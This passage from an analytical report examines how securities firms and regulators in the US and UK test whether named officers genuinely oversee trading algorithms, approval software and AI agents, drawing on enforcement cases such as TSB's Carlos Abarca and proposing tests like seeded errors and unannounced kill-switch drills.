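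The last column largely supports replacing reviewers with automatic controls in the cases of Knight's router and Citigroup's basket, where a limit would have acted before anyone could read a message. But a regulator writing after an accident knows exactly which control would have stopped it, which the firm did not know beforehand. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents with changes that prevented only the same problem from recurring, and a firm that adopted only the controls in the table would be making a similar mistake. Someone still has to look for the faults that no limit covers, and none of these firms seems to have given anyone the time and information to do that well.

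### Did anyone find that an officer failed to understand the system?

None of these cases rests on a finding that a named officer lacked technical understanding.

The SEC came closest to the subject in its findings about Knight's chief executive, which covered what he noticed and believed when he signed. It did not find that he misunderstood the router or that he should have understood it. Its findings about other employees concern the controls they failed to consider and their disagreement over what the written procedures required.

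The two British regulators likewise made no finding about how well a senior manager understood the software in their accounts of the Citigroup trade. The FCA found that the trader did not realise they had made an error. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders elsewhere in the business changed a limit on automated price quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the approval that the firm's policy required, and that they did not know they needed it. They could have made this mistake even if they had understood the quoting software perfectly.

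FINRA's summary of the Robinhood case describes how little oversight the principals exercised but doesn't assess whether they understood the bots. In its summary of the Webull case, FINRA blames the automated system and the firm's due diligence. At Two Sigma, by contrast, some employees understood the weakness well enough to identify it years before the firm acted, according to the SEC.

This omission is weak evidence that the officers knew enough. All of these actions were against firms, and a regulator can show that a firm's system was unreasonable by identifying a missing limit or a check that nobody made. Proving that an executive did not understand the software would take more work and add little to such a case, particularly where no rule required that understanding. To find out whether Knight's chief executive understood the router, the SEC would have had to ask him what he thought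 it would do if it failed to keep count of its orders. There is no record of that question in the SEC's order against Knight.

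## Does personal liability make an officer's oversight real?

When a securities firm pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost, and the officer named in its procedures may lose nothing. Regulators in the United States and Britain can also penalise the officer personally, which gives her a reason to learn how the software works before she signs off on it. The strength of that reason depends on what the law requires of her, how often regulators enforce it, and whether she could have prevented the faults they might blame her for.

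### Failure to supervise in the United States

Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can censure, suspend or bar an individual who has "failed reasonably to supervise" someone under her supervision who broke the securities laws. The Act gives her a defence with two parts. First, the firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. Second, she must have reasonably carried out her own duties under them, with no reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them.

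Karen Doyle, the hypothetical principal who approved options accounts based on made-up incomes, followed her procedures exactly. That might not protect her, because the procedures didn't cover changes to the application form, and the SEC could argue that nobody could have expected them to catch the fault. But the SEC would first need to find that someone she supervised had broken the law. The marketing team, which made the income question optional, does not report to her, and the model is not a person. Congress wrote this test for people who supervise salespeople, and it is hard to apply when software does the work.

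FINRA can bring a case more easily because, as its *Regulatory Notice 22-10* points out, it can do so under Rule 3110 without proving that anyone broke another rule. Responsibility starts with the firm's president and passes down by delegation. The president keeps it unless he delegates reasonably and neither knows nor has reason to know that the delegate is performing badly. A designated supervisor must investigate signs of possible misconduct ("red flags") and act reasonably on what she finds.

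Most of the March 2022 notice concerns chief compliance officers. FINRA treats their job as advice, so the title alone does not make them liable. FINRA's head of enforcement, Jessica Hopper, makes the same point in Dechert's *Supervisory Liability for CCOs Under FINRA Rule 3110*. A chief compliance officer becomes liable only if the firm has given her supervisory duties and she performs them unreasonably. The firm can assign these duties in its written procedures or informally, for instance by asking her to review customers' trading during a busy month. At Doyle's firm, a chief compliance officer would be more exposed to liability if the manual made her responsible for writing the procedures than if she only commented on a draft.

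FINRA may still decide not to charge her. It is more likely to do so if she knew of several red flags and did nothing, if she failed to establish or enforce procedures for part of the business, or if her failure led to a violation that harmed customers. Several facts count in her favour:

- the firm gave her too little staff, budget or training
- competing duties overloaded her
- the firm defined her responsibilities poorly, or gave other people overlapping ones
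- the firm had just entered a new business and she needed time to update its procedures
- she tried in good faith to do the job, for example by telling the firm's leaders about these problems.

FINRA also considers whether it would be better to bring a case against the firm, its president or a manager closer to the failure. This gives an overloaded officer a practical reason to complain. A compliance chief who warns the chief executive that one principal can't properly check 300 applications in four hours is better protected than one who says nothing, and the warning leaves the chief executive more exposed to liability if he doesn't act.

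FINRA rarely charges compliance chiefs personally. Of its nearly 440 actions over supervisory failures between 2018 and 2021, only 28 included a charge against a compliance chief, and 18 of those chiefs were also the firm's chief executive or president. The other ten amount to two or three a year in an industry of about 3,400 firms. A compliance chief may reasonably worry more about losing her job for blocking a profitable product than about being charged.

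### Carlos Abarca and the letter from SABIS

British senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, meaning those a regulator could fairly expect of someone in their position. The regulator must prove that a manager did not take them. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they did, but dropped the plan before it took effect. Separately, Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

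In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, under the conduct rule. TSB is a retail bank, but the FCA applies an equivalent rule to senior managers at securities firms. The case is useful because the PRA's final notice details what he relied on.

TSB decided in 2015 to move from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent, would build and run it. Abarca was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. He had technical experience, having run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB.

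TSB had plenty of warning that SABIS might struggle. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors. Some services, including cash machines and the mobile app, moved early and ran into problems. A report in October 2017, which Abarca helped to produce, found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery was too slow. The same month, TSB's board heard that the bank still could not understand the risks in the service SABIS would provide. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

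On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the main migration, SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that "we feel comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. Three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready, after SABIS asked them only the day before. The fourth did so on 10 April. All but one of these confirmations carried caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

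Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he signed an attestation for the board. It matched the other executives' attestations except for one extra paragraph, in which he declared that SABIS was prepared and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter, although the memo recommending the migration ran to 972 pages.

TSB migrated over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Customers' data moved successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

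The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter. Parts of the letter described what SABIS intended or expected rather than what it had done. He knew that tests were unfinished but got no further formal assurance. He did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed its subcontractors' statements, and the early problems had given him reason to doubt SABIS's own statements. The PRA did not accept that contracts meeting its outsourcing rules were enough, and it applied those rules just as strictly even though SABIS and TSB belonged to the same group.

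The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

The PRA based these findings on the steps Abarca took to obtain evidence, not on whether he understood the technology. Some of the steps he missed would have been easy. The outstanding tests finished on 17 April, the day he signed, so he could have asked SABIS for the results and a new letter.

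Doyle's tick beside "received and reviewed" on her supplier's validation report resembles Abarca's paragraph. But Abarca had watched SABIS struggle for months, while nobody told Doyle that 11 customers had corrected their incomes. A British regulator would have a weaker case against her than against him, unless it could show that a reasonable officer would have arranged to receive such complaints.

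The accountability regime came into force on 7 March 2016, the first day of the period the PRA examined. Abarca therefore faced personal liability throughout the migration, but that liability did not prevent the failure. One case cannot show how many other failures the threat of liability prevented.

### Britain's argument about AI in 2026

The Abarca decision leaves senior managers to work out what reasonable steps would be for an AI system. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked the FCA to explain this by the end of the year. The committee wanted practical guidance on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and on the level of assurance expected from them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services,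 lawmakers say* reports that it also wanted to know how far senior managers should understand the systems they oversee.

Lawyers were asking for much the same thing. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that they were concerned gaps in the rules could leave managers liable for AI failures. The industry was more cautious, and Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) describes a view that new standards would overlap with existing ones.

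In April, the regulators and the Treasury published replies rejecting the committee's accusation that the regulators had taken a "wait and see" approach, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how its existing rules apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In July, the Mills Review, which the FCA's board had commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the senior managers' regime unchanged but recognised that it would come under growing pressure as AI moves from helping people to acting for them (Freshfields, 2026). A manager might then be held responsible for trades that no employee chose.

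On 19 October, the FCA answered the committee by publishing *AI in financial services*, which contains 20 short case studies of good and poor practice and creates no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces the case studies to a commitment the FCA made to the committee in March. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and seeking information and expertise where they need it. Human oversight should be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise.

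This establishes that a senior manager can't treat AI as somebody else's responsibility, but not how much she must understand or whether reading a supplier's 60-page report would be enough. BCLP lawyer David Rundle complained in November that the publication sheds little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026). The complaint seems fair on the level of assurance, and a manager would learn more from the PRA's findings about Abarca. The FCA could reply that what counts as reasonable steps depends on the facts. It plans to update the material and is working on a framework for AI agents that will cover delegated authority and accountability, according to The Paypers.

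Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. There is a good case for this view, because a reviewer with 48 seconds for each file can reject one account, whereas an executive can change the form, hire more reviewers or withdraw the model. However, the executive learns about faults largely from people who look at individual decisions. The Financial Stability Board itself, in its October 2026 guidance, still asks firms to decide when an agent needs human approval, so the two forms of oversight are better seen as complements.

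### What does liability encourage an officer to do?

Liability gives an officer a reason to learn what she is signing for. If Doyle had faced losing 15% of a year's pay, she might have asked what the model does with a blank income field. Liability can also help her refuse to sign. The head of the retail business can dismiss a vague worry about a dashboard, but would find it harder to tell a colleague to risk a personal fine. FCA rules strengthen the incentive by barring a firm from paying an employee's fine or insuring against it.

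The threat of personal liability also encourages defensive paperwork. An officer whose defence depends on the steps she took will want a record of each one, so she may collect attestations from every supplier and minutes of every meeting. Some of these records are useful, such as a written warning about staffing. But a question she asks to protect herself looks much like one she asks because she wants the answer, until one sees what she does about a bad answer.

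Personal liability can even discourage an officer from looking for problems. Part of the American defence depends on her having no reasonable cause to believe that people are ignoring the procedures. If she asks for a list of every skipped income question, she may gain such a cause and a problem she lacks the budget to fix. Her duty to perform her role reasonably should prevent her from deliberately avoiding this information, but a regulator will find it hard to prove that she should have requested a report that never existed.

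Personal liability may also deter capable people from taking the role. A data scientist who understands exactly how the approval model could fail can work elsewhere, and may decline to be responsible for it. The firm might then appoint someone who accepts because he does not see the danger. This is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives rather than a measured effect.

### Blame without control

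The objection most specific to automation comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it. The operator acts like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automation had left them little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

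Doyle could easily be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent, because she signs for a model she did not choose and a form she cannot change. Punishing her would leave the cause in place, so her successor would approve the next $85,000 income. FINRA is willing to look for someone more directly involved, which reduces this danger, but it is not obliged to.

Abarca, by contrast, had authority over the migration and had played a major part in postponing it the year before. He could have demanded better evidence and argued for another delay. Elish's concern therefore counts against making people liable without giving them the information and authority to prevent the fault, not against personal liability in general. Elish interprets well-known accidents, which shows how such blame arises but not how common it is.

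### How large would the penalty have to be?

The threat of a personal fine might scare an officer, but it might also help show whether the officer's oversight is real. If only someone with real oversight would risk a fine, accepting that risk would be evidence of the oversight. Bauer models this idea formally, but for penalty clauses in contracts, not regulators' fines.

In the model, a client buys work done by AI, and the provider claims to have capable people who can step in if it fails. The client can't tell whether this is true, because the work looks the same either way until something goes wrong. A capable provider can stand out by promising to pay a large sum after a proven failure. Economists call this *separation* because the promise separates capable providers from incapable ones.

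Let *v* be the value of the work, *θ* the probability that the client can prove a failure when one happens, and *L* the promised payment. Separation requires *L* to be at least *v*/*θ*, so that the client recovers the full loss on average. If the work is worth £100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the provider must promise at least £200,000. *L* also cannot exceed what the provider can pay or *m* × *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that people expect a court to enforce. In this example, *m* must be at least 2. If the client checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, the checks will miss many of the same errors, so *θ* will fall and the required promise will grow.

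English courts can enforce a clause worth more than the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that a court might recognise the upkeep of human backup as such an interest, but only where promises of this kind could actually separate providers. That makes the process circular, because separation depends on what people expect courts to enforce. The model expresses this as:

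next *m* = 1 + *λ* × *F*(the smaller of *m* and *ℓ*)

Here *λ* is the most a court would add to plain compensation, *ℓ* is the provider's reachable capital as a multiple of *v*, and *F* is the share of cases in which that multiple is enough for separation.

If everyone expects plain compensation, *m* is 1 and stays there, because no promise is large enough to separate providers and courts see no interest to protect. If *λ* is large enough, there is a second stable outcome with larger enforceable promises, and a tipping point between the two. Bauer puts the tipping point for England at 1.77. Above it, expectations rise towards the higher multiple, and below it they fall back to 1. If insurers withdraw for long enough, providers' capital can drop below the tipping point and lower expectations, which then stay low even after insurance returns.

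Bauer chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from market data. He knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. He also runs a compliance consultancy, which benefits if clients value proof of oversight.

For the argument to apply to a named officer, she would have to know how good her oversight was, and the penalty would have to follow from a proven failure and be large compared with the harm. Doyle doesn't know that her oversight is empty, so her willingness to sign is weak evidence that it works. American and British regulators penalise unreasonable conduct, so an officer who took reasonable steps owes nothing even if the software fails badly. Abarca's fine was about 0.4% of what TSB paid the PRA. The limits courts place on contract penalties don't apply to regulators' fines. The argument applies better where a broker rents software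 from a supplier that promises human checks. The broker could ask the supplier to pay a multiple of any proven loss, and a refusal could suggest that the supplier doubts its checks.

### What the evidence shows

The most direct evidence about Britain's regime comes from an opinion survey in the PRA's 2020 evaluation, in which about 95% of respondents thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Respondents had some reason to answer favourably because a regulator was asking about its own rules, and the survey did not measure whether managers found more faults.

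*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) offers a better comparison. It examines nineteenth-century New England banks whose managers could lose personal property if the bank failed. New marital property laws protected wives' wealth, but only for couples who married after the change. Managers who married later therefore had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability did restrain those managers, but they understood the risks they were choosing, whereas Doyle can't see the risk.

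Two experiments come closer to supervising software. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students carry out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The students could check the aid against other instruments. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias.

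But in an earlier study of 25 professional pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. So a firm can't assume that naming an officer in its manual will make her check the software more often.

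## How can a firm or an examiner test whether oversight is real?

In draft guidance from June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) calls oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and nominal if they only tick boxes. In the final version from October, the FSB still asks for all three, according to Swissinfo's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos*. An officer named to oversee the software can have one of these without the others, so a firm or an examiner needs several tests.

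### Can the officer explain the last failure?

The easiest test is to interview the officer without the developer in the room. An examiner asks what the system cannot do, when it last went wrong, how the firm found out and what changed afterwards. Karen Doyle, for instance, would have had to explain what her model does when a customer leaves the income field blank.

If the officer gives a vague answer, such as "the supplier validates it every year", or says the system has never failed, that suggests she oversees it only on paper. A model that has scored tens of thousands of applications has almost certainly made mistakes, so probably nobody told her about them. The claim that the system has never failed may be true, though, if the firm installed it last month.

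A firm can coach its officer for an interview by giving her a page with three of the model's limits and one failure to memorise. To get round this, the examiner can pick a recent file, ask her to predict what the model would do if the customer earned half as much, and then run the altered file with her. The interview can still mislead, because some officers talk well about systems they never look at and some careful reviewers freeze in front of an examiner. The examiner also learns little from it about whether the officer has time to use what she knows.

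### Time per review and overrides

Most approval software records when a reviewer opens a file and when she decides. To learn how long a proper reading takes, the firm can time two experienced principals on 30 files. If they need three minutes and the reviewer's median is four seconds, she is probably not reading most files, since a person who reads 240 words a minute gets through only 16 words in that time.

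Long review times are much weaker evidence than short ones. A file left open during lunch counts as a 40-minute review, and a reviewer who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave files open deliberately. Short times can also be legitimate. A principal may study 20 difficult files for ten minutes each and pass the routine ones quickly because a program has already checked them. The examiner should therefore look at the whole spread of times and check whether the difficult files took longer.

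The firm can also count overrides, the decisions in which a reviewer rejects or changes the system's proposal. The FSB's draft suggests investigating people who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations unchanged. It gives equal attention to people whose overrides suggest that the agent is pursuing the wrong aims.

A low override rate can mean that the reviewer isn't checking or that the system makes few errors. If one recommendation in 1,000 is faulty, a perfect reviewer would override about four of a month's 4,200 files (0.1%), and a reviewer who never looks would override none. Setting a target would make things worse, because a principal who hears that examiners like to see 2% could meet it by refusing 84 customers a month, most of whom deserved approval.

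The reasons for each override are more informative than the override rate. An examiner can check a reason like "claims 20 years' experience but is 23" against the file, but can't check "reviewer's judgement". The examiner should also ask how many overrides a manager later reversed. If the head of sales restored most of the refused accounts, the reviewer may have the ability but not the authority to oversee the software.

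### Seeded errors

Seeded errors come closest of all the tests to measuring the catch rate. Someone outside the reviewer's team takes old applications, introduces a known fault into each and places them in her queue. A block prevents the firm from opening an account from any of them. Airports test baggage screeners the same way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them.

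To allow for indiscriminate refusals, the firm should compare how often she rejects the seeded files with how often she rejects sound ones.

It also matters where in the process the firm inserts the test error. If Doyle's firm had typed a false income directly into the files in her queue, it would have tested only how she handled what was on her screen. If it had submitted test applications through the customer app and skipped the income question, she would have seen $85,000 on every one and missed them all. Her catch rate of zero would not have been her fault, and it would have led the firm to the software that filled in the blanks.

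Firms can easily make this test too lenient. The planted faults may be obvious, a colleague may warn the reviewer, or the seeded files may all carry the same date. Frequent seeding can also make the reviewer more alert than she is when faults are rare. Drawing the faults from the firm's own past mistakes and customer complaints keeps them realistic, but leaves out kinds of fault that nobody has found yet.

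Seeded errors are a suitable test for people who review queues of accounts, advice or alerts. To test oversight of an AI agent, the firm could plant a wrong step in a proposed plan, such as a transfer to the wrong account, and see whether the person approving the plan stops it. Nobody should plant a faulty order in a live market, so a trading firm has to run the test in a simulation.

### An unannounced drill of the kill function

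RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have a kill function, as Charles Russell Speechlys explains. Besides testing that the function works, a firm or examiner can run a drill that nobody on the desk expects, to see whether a person will use it.

On an ordinary afternoon, the firm's auditors can make a copy of the trading system behave as if an algorithm were buying out of control. They record when the alert appears, when someone notices it, when that person decides to act and when the last order disappears. Recording each time separately helps them find the cause of a delay. Nine minutes before anyone notices the alert may mean the desk gets too many alerts, while the same delay between noticing and deciding may mean the trader was looking for a manager who could give permission.

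The drill is useful when the usual trader is on holiday, since Citigroup's mistaken basket arrived just after one desk had handed its monitoring to another. Using a simulated system is safer, because stopping a real algorithm could leave the firm holding shares it had meant to offset with other trades.

A fast result can be misleading, because the trader may have learned the drill's date in advance, or may guess that she is in a drill and press the button sooner than she would if a mistake could cost the firm £1 million. Some drills should therefore simulate a busy but healthy market, in which the right decision is to let the algorithm run.

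The same test works for systems that do not trade. A broker can ask its principal to suspend automatic account approvals and see how long that takes. For agents, the FSB's draft allows for controls that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return of the work to people. Whoever runs the drill should then check what the agent left unfinished. For example, if the agent was stopped after selling a customer's fund but before sending her the money, someone has to fix that.

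### Has the officer stopped anything, and who informs her?

An officer's authority is easiest to see when she has used it against someone's wishes. An examiner can ask for a list of every system the firm deployed in the past two years and every system the officer delayed, changed or refused in that time. Emails from the time are better evidence than her memory. The FSB describes a bank that postponed further deployment of a machine-learning model after poor test results and kept using its existing non-AI model.

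If an officer approved 30 releases, each on the day it arrived, her approval probably made no difference. But an officer who has never refused a release may have spent months getting the developers to fix faults before they asked for her signature. In that case, her comments should appear in their drafts. A firm can also fake a refusal by having its officer delay a project that was already late, so the examiner should ask what the firm lost by the delay and who objected.

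A named officer can stop only what she hears about. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that some trading firms checked for algorithm changes that staff had wrongly classified as immaterial. In some other cases, the board received no management information about deployments.

The examiner can then list the reports the officer receives and find out who produced each one. If they all come from the developers or the supplier, as Doyle's did, the officer will learn about a fault only if the people responsible for it have noticed it and chosen to tell her. The FSB's draft would have staff who did not help design a system monitor it after deployment. She can also learn about faults from customer complaints, losses and a sample drawn by internal auditors.

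A report may look independent when it isn't, for example if an audit team puts its own logo on a chart that the developers supplied. The examiner can check by tracing one figure back to its origin, such as by comparing the average income on a dashboard with the incomes that 50 customers entered. The officer also has to use the reports she receives, and she may not read a 200-page monthly pack even if it comes from an independent team.

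### One month of approvals

Suppose an examiner visits a broker where a principal reviewed 4,200 of the software's approvals in a month. Her median review took four seconds, and she overrode the software four times, or about 0.1%. Internal auditors also planted 40 errors in her queue, which are not counted in those figures, and she caught six of them.

The principal caught six of the 40 seeded errors, or 15%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. Even at 29%, she would miss about seven in ten errors of the kind the auditors planted. The override rate alone could be explained by excellent software and a careful principal, but these results make that explanation hard to defend.

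The examiner can also estimate how many faulty approvals got through. If all four of the reviewer's overrides were correct, and she catches real faults at the same 15% rate, the month's files contained about 27 faulty approvals (4 ÷ 0.15), and about 23 of them became open accounts. The two ends of the interval for that rate give totals of 14 and 57 faulty approvals. The real uncertainty is wider, because four overrides is a small sample and real faults may be easier or harder to see than planted ones.

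The examiner may reasonably conclude that this approval step misses most such faults, and that the principal's signature is weak evidence that an account is sound. At a median of four seconds, she probably isn't reading most files.

The examiner cannot conclude from these results that haste caused the misses. Suppose eight of the seeded files contained a visible contradiction and the reviewer caught five, while the other 32 required a comparison with an earlier application that her screen did not show, and she caught one. Slowing down would help with the three contradictions she missed but do almost nothing for the other 31 faults. The figures also do not prove that she is negligent, because the firm may have given her 200 files a day on top of another job, and they do not measure how well the executive above her oversees the model as a whole.

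The test results also do not settle whether the firm broke the law. FINRA's Rule 3110 sets no minimum catch rate, and the firm could point out that it measured the problem itself. Its position would be much worse if it had received the same result a year earlier and changed nothing. That risk gives firms a reason not to run the test. Examiners could reduce this incentive by treating a firm that finds a low catch rate and acts on it more leniently than one that never tested.

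### What do regulators ask?

IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) gives securities regulators a common starting point for examining firms. It includes example questions for planning examinations and a standalone version for examiners to use on site, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). Its detailed tools cover governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping.

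On governance, the toolkit covers whether the human overseer has the necessary capabilities and knows the system's design and limitations, and whether anyone is sufficiently accountable for the oversight. Mondaq's summary adds the question of whether a person would detect a problem and be able to resolve it before it caused harm. A firm could answer the first two questions with a training certificate and an organisation chart. The third is harder to answer on paper, and a drill or a set of deliberately planted errors would test it best.

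IOSCO also notes that regulators most often collect data through firms' reports and through examinations, and that only a few monitor in real time. So if a firm doesn't record review times or the reasons for overrides, an examiner will have little to study except signatures.

In its review of ten trading firms, the FCA looked at whether each firm's self-assessment covered every part of RTS 6, how good it was, and what evidence supported its conclusions. In September 2025 the FCA released, under freedom of information law, the data request it had sent those firms. In the same response, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA said it had used attestations with two firms and had sent no further data requests since the review.

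An attestation is a firm's formal statement that it has taken, or will take, an action the regulator requires. The FCA's *Attestations* explains that the statement makes senior individuals clearly accountable, "often without our ongoing regulatory involvement". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2015) warned signatories that they were making a personal commitment with potentially serious consequences. It also expected firms to press them to sign, because the regulator might otherwise intervene by other means, such as ordering an outside expert's review.

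The regulator's remedy for weak oversight can itself be a signed attestation. This is better than an ordinary certificate in one respect: it usually covers a specific action, such as repairing a control by a certain date, so a later inspection can show whether the firm did it. But Carlos Abarca also signed an attestation, relying on a letter he had not checked. The FCA could ask for the result of a drill or test along with the signature, which would give the signatory a reason to run one.

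The industry would probably resist making such tests compulsory. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, told the FSB that its sound practices and case studies should not turn into prescriptive requirements. That objection is reasonable for fixed thresholds, because a 60% catch rate might be excellent for catching subtle manipulation but dreadful for catching missing signatures. A rule could still require a firm to measure and explain its catch rate without setting a pass mark.

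### Remedies for nominal oversight

If the tests show that an officer's oversight is nominal, the firm could pair her with a technical deputy who understands the system and can stop it without asking permission. The officer would remain accountable. The firm would have to pay another senior salary and accept that the deputy will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. A broker with 12 employees may have to share a part-time expert with other firms, and that expert may be unreachable when something breaks. If the deputy reports to the head of trading, the power to stop the system will exist only on paper. The officer may also leave everything to the deputy and learn even less. For AI agents, the deputy needs to be able to withdraw the agents' access to other systems, including at night. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The FCA found that technically strong compliance staff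 challenged developers more, but it did not measure whether their firms had fewer failures.

Outside validation is done by someone who did not build the system. At some firms in the FCA's review, external auditors examined the annual self-assessment, which often led to recommendations that the firm then tracked. This is evidence that outsiders find things to improve, but these auditors reviewed the firm's assessment of its own compliance, so they might not have found a flaw in an algorithm. Small brokers that rent the same software could share the cost of validating it, but each would still have to test its own settings and data. An AI agent's abilities can change whenever it gains a new tool, so an earlier validation may no longer apply. The firm also usually chooses and pays the validator, which may discourage harsh findings.

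Hard automatic limits have the best evidence for preventing single large errors, since they blocked $248 billion of Citigroup's mistaken basket without human intervention. They cost little to run, but someone has to set them, update them and deal with the sound decisions they block. The FCA found that many trading firms place them on an internal server, which stops an order that breaches a limit from leaving the firm. A small firm can often use limits provided by its broker or software supplier. For agents that handle money, the FSB's draft suggests human approval above a certain value and no direct access to payment systems. An agent with a £10,000 limit per payment could still make ten payments of £9,000, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total.

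Software can also help the reviewer, for instance by showing a customer's earlier answers beside the new ones. In one version, which the FSB calls "AI-in-the-loop", AI monitors for problems and people respond to its alerts. Large numbers of agents may make this unavoidable. The FSB accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring, but holds firms and individuals ultimately accountable. The experiments on reviewers give mixed support, since one improved display raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy. The added software must also be overseen, and small firms would mostly have to buy it, which would make them more dependent on suppliers.

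The last remedy is to drop approval of individual decisions where it adds nothing, as FINRA did for late instructions on dividing bulk orders. This saves money and ends a false reassurance. At the invented broker, however, approval does add something, because it catches four faulty files a month. If four seconds were also the principal's average time per file, she would spend about four hours and 40 minutes a month on her 4,200 files. She could instead use that time to read 93 files properly, at three minutes each. With 27 faulty files in the month and a 60% catch rate, she would then find only about one every three months.

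The firm would learn more about how the model fails from a random sample, but the reviewer's skimming prevents more bad accounts. Before it drops her review, the firm should therefore write automatic checks for the faults she already catches. If the accounts are for options, Rule 2360 would also have to change.

Dropping human approval makes the most sense for small, reversible steps, such as an agent looking up a customer's holdings. CNA reports that the FSB's final guidance describes more intensive human oversight as critical for higher-risk uses.

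| Remedy | Main cost | Fit for small firms | Fit for AI agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical deputy with power to stop | A senior salary and some mistaken stops | Poor, unless several firms share one | Good, if someone is always on call | Indirect: knowledgeable staff challenge developers more |
| Outside validation | Fees for each review | Fair, if firms share the cost | Weak, unless repeated after changes | Auditors' reviews often led to improvements |
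| Hard automatic limits | Upkeep and blocked sound decisions | Good | Good, with limits on totals as well as single actions | Strong for large single errors, weak for subtle ones |
| Software that helps reviewers | Another system to buy and oversee | Fair, but adds dependence on suppliers | Often unavoidable | Mixed results in experiments |
| Dropping individual approval | Loss of the faults that reviewers still catch | Good, where the law allows it | Good for reversible steps only | FINRA's judgement of one rule, without a count of faults |

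Whichever remedy a firm chooses, it can repeat the seeded errors afterwards to see whether the catch rate has risen, but it needs to plant enough of them to distinguish a real change from chance. If the principal caught 12 of 40 the following month, her rate would have doubled to 30%. Yet a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. With 160 seeded errors and the same 15% catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 10% and 21%. A small broker could reach 160 by planting 40 every quarter for a year, provided it did not change the software or the reviewer's task during that time.
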